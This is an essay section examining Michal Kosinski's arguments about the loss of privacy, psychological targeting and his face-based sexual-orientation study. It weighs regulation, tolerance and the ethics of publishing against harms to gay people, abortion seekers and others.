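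Kosinski described an especially hard case in his interview with the Psychology of Technology Institute. Facebook sells a service called lookalike audiences. An advertiser uploads a list of e-mail addresses or phone numbers, and Facebook shows the advertisement to other users who resemble the people on the list. Kosinski imagined the Westboro Baptist Church, an American church notorious for its anti-gay protests, uploading 10,000 addresses of gay people from an online forum. The church could then advertise a petition to millions of similar users, collect the e-mail addresses of those who responded, and harass them. Facebook would not know that it had been looking for gay people, and the people it found would not know why they had seen the advertisement.

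Facebook's owner, Meta, still offered lookalike audiences in 2025, though its terms require advertisers to have permission to use the addresses they upload. In 2022 it stopped letting advertisers select people explicitly by health, race, politics, religion or sexual orientation. But Goethals and colleagues point out that a model used to target advertisements can still infer such traits from other data, even if no one specifies them.

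Kosinski overstates how well the scheme would work when he says the church could be sure most of the people who clicked were gay. Gay people are a small minority, so even a good lookalike audience would include many straight people, some of whom also sign petitions. Their presence wouldn't protect the gay people on the list, and the church might not care much about its mistakes.

A rule about sexual orientation is hard to enforce in the middle of this process, where Facebook sees only that some users resemble others, but easier to enforce at the beginning and the end. In Europe, the church would break the law as soon as it copied and uploaded the list, because it knows what the people on it have in common.

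The United States has also restricted the use of a predictive tool. After lawsuits over discrimination, Facebook replaced lookalike audiences for American housing, job and credit advertisements with a version that was supposed to ignore traits such as age and sex. The Justice Department argued that the new version still discriminated, and in 2022 Meta agreed to stop using it. Removing the named traits had not been enough, but restricting the tool's use works even if nobody finds out which trait the algorithm relies on.

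### The paper with Matz and Appel

Kosinski has himself argued for regulating how data is used. In *Privacy in the Age of Psychological Targeting* (2020), Sandra Matz, Ruth Appel and Kosinski discuss psychological targeting, the practice of predicting people's traits from their digital footprints in order to influence them. Drawing on the theory of contextual integrity, they call notice and consent outdated and say that the debate should move from who collects which data to how they use it.

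The three give their reasons in *Rethinking privacy in the age of psychological targeting*, a 2019 post on the LSE Business Review blog. People who share their location may not know that it can reveal depression. People also object to some uses of their data much more than others. In a survey cited in the post, 75% of social media users found it acceptable for platforms to use their data to recommend events, but only 37% accepted it for political messages. The three suggest that governments could regulate psychological targeting directly, for example by banning it from political campaigns. They also want protective defaults, so that companies would have to ask people to opt in instead of leaving them to opt out.

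The post appeared less than four months after Kosinski said that "the war is lost". The two positions are compatible if he meant the war against the most determined outsiders, since a ban on targeted campaigning could restrain political parties at home without restraining Russia. But the paper also recommends "disclosure by choice", under which people decide when to give up some privacy for a better service. That choice makes sense only if people who decline keep a meaningful amount of privacy. Matz is the paper's first author, so the wording may not be Kosinski's, but he is a co-author. On this evidence, he believes that law and good defaults can protect a fair amount of privacy in everyday life, so "the war is lost" is a misleading summary of his view.

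### The charge of fatalism

One argument against privacy fatalism is that a protection can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. In the Privacy Guides interview, Véliz compares the safeguards she wants for data with seat belts and speed limits. Speed limits remain in force even though some drivers ignore them. Enforcement also sometimes reaches large companies. In October 2026, a headline on the German site netzpolitik.org reported that a Microsoft subsidiary must pay a record fine over sensitive data from Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men. Such fines add to the cost of profiling, which technology is greatly reducing.

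The other complaint is that the belief that privacy is lost benefits the people who collect data. In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), the communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow describe people who want control over their information but feel they cannot have it. They argue that companies encourage this feeling, for instance with privacy policies full of jargon, because resigned customers keep using the service and don't organise against it. The legal scholar Neil Richards, in *Why Privacy Matters* (2021), rejects the slogan that privacy is dead and treats privacy as a question of what rules should govern information about people, which remains open however much others know. Véliz goes further and says that predictions about people are often "power plays in disguise", which present what the predictor wants as a description of the future.

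These writers are responding to a general attitude rather than to Kosinski in particular, and those who criticize him by name mostly object to his research. Véliz's point applies much better to a company that profits from data than to a professor who keeps warning people about it. Draper and Turow's point is harder for him to answer, because a sentence like "the war is lost" can make people feel resigned whatever its author intended.

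Kosinski's best reply is that false reassurance can be more dangerous than pessimism. A gay man in a hostile country who trusts his privacy settings may post something he would otherwise have kept to himself, and a law that works well in Belgium will not protect him. Kosinski wants people to prepare for the loss of privacy while there is still time, but he has not told them to stop trying to protect it.

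But a forecast about privacy, unlike one about a hurricane, may well affect the outcome. Voters who think privacy is already lost are less likely to ask for a ban or a safer default, so companies are less likely to face one. If his 2013 paper did prompt Facebook to hide people's Likes, his own warning helped to change how much privacy people have.

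## Tolerance in place of secrecy, and the defence of publishing the research

Wang and Kosinski end their 2018 face paper by arguing that a post-privacy world would be much safer if its inhabitants were well educated, tolerant and committed to equal rights. Kosinski had already made a similar case in a talk for Stanford's business school. *Michal Kosinski Shares His Vision of a World without Privacy* (Clausen, 2017) introduced the talk as an "optimistic vision of a world with less privacy but more tolerance".

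On this view, exposure harms people in two stages. Somebody learns a fact about a person, and then somebody acts on it. A neighbour who learns that a man is gay can do him little harm in Amsterdam but a great deal in Dakar. Secrecy is meant to prevent the first stage, and tolerance and human rights law the second. If Kosinski is right that nobody can now control the first stage, it makes sense to put more effort into preventing the second.

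Kosinski (2016) gave a practical example in *Written Testimony of Michal Kosinski*, addressed to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. He said an employer hiring software engineers may rank them by conscientiousness or cognitive ability but not by gender. A model could estimate all three from digital footprints. The rule protects women even if the employer knows their gender, because it restricts how the employer can use that information.

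### Sharing data more widely

Kosinski also worries about a huge store of data being held by only one company. He told the Psychology of Technology Institute that the company gains power and everyone else loses the benefits. His example was the genetic testing firm 23andMe, whose data the Gates Foundation might use to fight malaria in Africa. In *You are the product*, he argues that once privacy has gone, more transparency is better than less.

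This is a good argument for medical research and for letting people take their own records elsewhere, but sharing data is a poor way to protect anyone from a hostile outsider, because each new holder can lose or sell it. In 2023 hackers obtained information on almost seven million 23andMe customers and offered lists of people with Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry for sale. Two years later the company went bankrupt, and its genetic records became an asset it could sell to pay its creditors.

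Companies were already selling location data openly. KFF Health News' *Ask KHN-PolitiFact* reports that the news site Vice paid a data company $160 for a week of records on visits to Planned Parenthood, an American chain of clinics that provide abortions. The company later stopped selling these records, but until then a startup or an anti-abortion group could have bought them as easily as a journalist.

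Breaking up a data monopoly could mean copying a company's records, or it could mean letting researchers run their analyses on the company's own computers and take away only the results. Kosinski doesn't say which arrangement he has in mind, and the difference matters a lot to the people in the records.

### Where homosexuality is a crime

Over the long run, the law has become more tolerant of gay people. Stewart (2026) reports in *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90* that more than 90 countries had laws against gay sex at the start of the 2000s, and that the number fell to 63 before rising to 65. ILGA World, an international federation of LGBTI organisations that keeps its own list, also counted 65 in June 2026 and noted that the total had grown in 2025 for the first time in almost a decade. Burkina Faso passed its first such law in 2025, and Niger passed one in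 June 2026. Seven countries prescribe the death penalty for same-sex acts, according to GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time*.

Trinidad and Tobago's law on gay sex has changed three times since 2018. According to ABC News' *Top UK appeals court rules gay sex not a crime* (2026), the High Court struck down the ban in April 2018, an appeal court largely restored it in March 2025, and the country's final court of appeal in London struck it down again on 10 November 2026. The authorities had not enforced the ban in recent times, but a man who came out after the first ruling became a potential criminal again in 2025 and could not take back what he had told his neighbours.

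Senegal enforces its law against gay sex. In March 2026 parliament doubled the maximum sentence to ten years. Human Rights Watch's *Senegal* (2026) cites a local organisation's count of at least 212 arrests between February and July. Security officials said they had found suspects through phones seized earlier, accusations by third parties and raids on private premises. None of these methods requires a predictive algorithm. The authorities can use the contacts and messages on one man's phone to find others, so a man is safer if his friends delete their messages.

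These men are unlikely to see tolerance soon. The new law also punishes "promotion" of homosexuality and support for LGBT people and their organisations, so a Senegalese citizen who took Kosinski's advice and campaigned for tolerance could be committing a crime. Secrecy does harm too, since Human Rights Watch found that fear of arrest was keeping people away from HIV testing and treatment.

An accusation can do harm even if it fails in court. In August 2026 a judge dismissed the charges against 28 of 99 accused men. Many of those released have gone back to their normal lives, but in Erasing 76 Crimes' *People accused of homosexuality—who are later released—are being destroyed by the media* (2026), an observer of Senegalese public debate warned of the damage publicity does. An algorithm that wrongly labelled straight men as gay would expose them to the same treatment.

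### Period-tracking apps

In 2019, when Kosinski gave menstrual-cycle apps as an example of technology that people rightly want, the US Constitution protected the right to abortion. In June 2022 the Supreme Court removed that protection in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and about a dozen states soon banned nearly all abortions. States are still passing bans and restrictions, according to *2026 Repro Wrap Up*, a campaign group's review by Davis, Lubinsky and colleagues (2026). A woman who recorded her cycle in 2019 had no way of knowing that the ruling would turn previously harmless data into potential evidence of a crime, a change that the digital rights group EFF describes in *Reproductive Justice*.

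The historian of science Sarah Richardson, quoted by Roth (2026) in *Privacy, and menstrual tracking apps*, warns that an app could show that somebody had been pregnant and no longer was. This would be an unreliable inference. A miscarriage and an abortion can look the same in a record of periods, and stress or illness can make a period late. *Prosecution for a Missed Period* (2025), an American law review article, discusses the danger that prosecutors will treat an irregular cycle as evidence anyway, which could bring women who had never had an abortion under suspicion.

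So far, though, the best-known cases have rested on records of what people wrote, searched for or did:

- In Mississippi in 2018, prosecutors charged a woman with murder after a stillbirth and cited her past research into ending a pregnancy, as News From The States reports.
- In Nebraska in 2022, police used a warrant to get Facebook messages in which a mother and her 17-year-old daughter discussed abortion pills. The mother went to prison. The abortion took place before *Dobbs* and broke an older state law.
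- In Texas, a sheriff's office searched data from more than 83,000 number-plate cameras for a woman it suspected of ending her own pregnancy, according to Thomas (2026), in *We Want Texans to Know Their Rights*.

Upturn's *Fear, Uncertainty, and Period Trackers* advises that women who find a tracker useful can keep using one, though they may prefer an app that collects less data and stores it on the phone. Privacy International's *All Eyes on my Period* found that most of the apps it tested now work without an account or personal details. A company that receives a valid demand from the police may have to hand over the data it holds, but that data won't include a user's name if the company never collected it.

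Kosinski could reply that he wants rules on how data are used. Such rules could keep the police away from menstrual cycle records, but in Texas the legislature that banned abortion would have to pass them. Tolerance and legal protection depend on whoever is in power, and voters or judges can withdraw them within a few years. Old records remain available to the next government unless someone deletes them. The people who most need tolerance live where there is least of it, so if others give up on privacy too early, they suffer while they wait for it.

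### Whether exposure makes people more tolerant

Kosinski's optimism would have a firmer basis if exposure reduced prejudice. Someone who discovers that a favourite cousin is gay may find it harder to keep disliking gay people. Psychologists call this the contact hypothesis, which Gordon Allport set out in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), and there is good evidence for it. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies in 2006 and found an average correlation of −0.21 between contact with a group and prejudice against it. The correlation is modest, about as strong as the link between laboratory photographs and politics.

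Part of that correlation probably arises because tolerant people seek out more contact. Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green therefore limited their 2019 review to randomised experiments that measured prejudice at least a day after the contact, and found only 27. Contact usually reduced prejudice in these experiments, but there was hardly any evidence about the racial prejudices of older adults.

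These studies mostly concern people who meet openly, and involuntary exposure is different. The closest evidence comes from an American survey that Gregory Herek and John Capitanio published in 1996. Heterosexuals who knew gay people had warmer attitudes to gay people in general, particularly when a gay friend or relative had told them directly. An algorithm's guess, or a leaked list, takes that conversation away. (The survey can't prove that the conversation made the difference, because people tend to confide in those they expect to be kind.)

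Allport also thought that contact works best when the authorities support it and the two groups meet as equals, and neither condition holds where the police are making arrests. Nobody seems to have tested whether outing people against their will reduces prejudice, and an ethics committee would probably not allow the experiment. Until there is such evidence, the contact research supports making it safe for people to come out, but not exposing them.

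### The case for publishing the face study

Kosinski also uses the loss of privacy to defend his own research. He says that the tools already existed, that he built none of them, and that the public needed a warning. In the 2021 summary on Newswise, he wrote, "Do not shoot the messenger." He told Morgan that he was not trying to improve a bomb, only to detonate it in his laboratory and show how much damage it could do. He also drew a comparison with influenza, saying that telling people a virus is deadly does not make it deadly.

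Kosinski hesitated to publish the face paper. In 2018 he told Morgan that he "sat on" it for a year, partly because he feared hatred and losing his job, and then decided that keeping the knowledge from people was "morally inexcusable". In 2021 he told Simmons that he and his co-author had waited two or three years, had first shared the results with LGBTQ groups and policymakers, and had published only after reading about startups that offered the technology. The two periods may have different starting points, such as the first results and the finished paper. He also admitted to Simmons that his approach is paradoxical, because publishing a study to warn the public also informs dictators.

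His evidence that the tools existed is mixed. He found patent applications from 2008 to 2012 for inferring intimate traits from faces, and an Israeli startup claimed to recognise terrorists and paedophiles. But when he told Morgan that others were using the technology for "precisely the purpose" gay rights groups feared, he was referring to detecting criminals. As Morgan points out, following a known suspect with face recognition is different from working out a stranger's sexuality. And a startup's boast is weak evidence that its product works. Kosinski told Simmons he wanted people to know that these companies "are, actually, onto something", a message that could also help them sell their products.

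Kosinski's claim that he built no tool is true of the face-recognition network, which other people had made. But that network can't estimate anyone's sexuality until somebody fits another model to labelled faces, as Wang and Kosinski did. Kosinski's point is that this step is easy, but it turns a general tool into a dangerous one. On Newswise he extended the claim to his work on Facebook Likes, where it is weaker still. His 2016 testimony recommended models of that kind for hiring and linked to a public demonstration of one, called Apply Magic Sauce. It also warned that such models could reveal religion and sexual orientation.

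The influenza comparison also weakens his case more than he admits. Scientists agree that they should tell people how deadly a virus is, but they have argued fiercely about whether to publish experiments that make one easier to spread. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two teams to withhold details of how they had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets, and it changed its mind only after the teams had revised their papers. The face study falls somewhere between these two kinds of research, because it reports a danger but also gives some indication of how to create it.

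### The critics of the face study

Ashland Johnson of the Human Rights Campaign, an American LGBTQ organisation, called the study "junk science" that left millions of people "worse and less safe", because a brutal regime could use it to persecute people it believed to be gay. Gay rights groups asked Stanford to distance itself from the work. A mathematician told Kosinski on Twitter, "What you call academic research, I call weaponised algorithms." Kosinski also received death threats.

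In 2019 the Psychology of Technology Institute's interviewer suggested that some critics were torn between calling the study false and calling it dangerous, and Kosinski agreed. But a false study can also be dangerous. In a country where suspicion is enough for an arrest, a paper from Stanford may lead police to trust an inaccurate algorithm and arrest the wrong people.

Other scholars object to reading character from faces at all. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov compared new software said to recognise criminals with physiognomy, the old pseudoscience of judging people by their features, which racists had long used to present prejudice as measurement. The legal and technology scholars Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson later argued, in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, that legislatures should ban such systems. They held that accuracy does not justify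 them, because sorting people by appearance encourages others to rank them.

Kosinski told Simmons that these critics were "jumping to conclusions", since his politics study concerned facial images, including style and grooming, and made no claims about biology. That is a fair defence of the politics study, but it works less well for the 2018 paper, in which he and Wang linked their findings to the theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. He considers the privacy risk the same whatever the algorithm detects, so he could have warned about it without the hormone theory. Leaving the theory out would have removed much of the reason for comparing the paper to physiognomy.

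### myPersonality and Cambridge Analytica

Kosinski's position as a messenger became more awkward in May 2018, when New Scientist reported a security failure at myPersonality, the Facebook project that had supplied the data for his 2013 paper. The project, which he ran with Stillwell, had removed names from its data and shared it with about 280 people at nearly 150 universities and companies. Someone with access had posted a working username and password on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and they had stayed there for about four years. Anyone who found them could download personality scores and other details for about three million people. Removing the names gave limited protection, because some records included status updates that a stranger could try to match to a profile.

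No evidence has emerged that Kosinski caused the leak, and users had opted in to research. But the data was shared among academics and companies, much like the wide sharing he recommends, and it leaked because one person was careless. The data also supported more than the early work on Likes, since myPersonality's *Publications* includes the face study.

Kosinski's documented connection with Cambridge Analytica is slight. Morgan cites a report in the Swiss magazine *Das Magazin* that Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge, approached Kosinski on behalf of a company that was interested in his method and wanted the myPersonality database. According to the magazine, Kosinski broke off contact when he learned the company's name and found that it tried to influence elections. Cambridge Analytica said that it had had no dealings with him and used a different method, but Morgan calls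 the methods "undeniably similar".

### Whether "it will happen anyway" is a good enough reason

The episode still counts against the claim that his publications told bad actors nothing new. Kosinski says that Facebook, Netflix and Barack Obama's 2008 campaign were already ahead of his 2013 paper, and he may well be right. But if the magazine's account is correct, at least one company sought out his method in particular. The best-equipped organisations probably don't need his papers, but a provincial police chief or a small political consultancy might, and delaying their access by a few years could protect a lot of people.

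The argument that "it will happen anyway" can therefore justify publication only if the warning does more good than the head start does harm. In computer security, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the manufacturer first, so it can repair the software before criminals hear of it. No similar repair is possible for a face, so the people Kosinski is warning can do little except press for new laws or hope for tolerance. The more hopeless he makes individual protection sound, the more his defence depends on legislators acting on his warning.

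Kosinski's defence of publishing would be much stronger if the drafters of the European ban on inferring sexual orientation from faces had relied on the 2018 study, or if a company had dropped a product because of it. The best candidate so far for such an effect is Facebook's change to its Likes settings, though it is unproven that his research prompted the change. Evidence that a police force had built a classifier after reading the paper would count heavily against him. No such case is publicly known, but a police force would have strong reason to keep one secret.

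Kosinski could perhaps have given much the same warning at less risk by testing whether faces reveal a less dangerous trait, such as smoking. He told Simmons that he chose sexual orientation because it seemed to be among the greatest threats, and a study of smokers would have attracted less attention. His critics' approach can also discourage researchers from doing such work or discussing it openly. Kosinski told Morgan that after Facebook published an experiment on its users' emotions in 2014, the public "bullied them into silence" and the company stopped talking about such work. He added that, after the reaction to the face study, none of his students would ever do anything similar.
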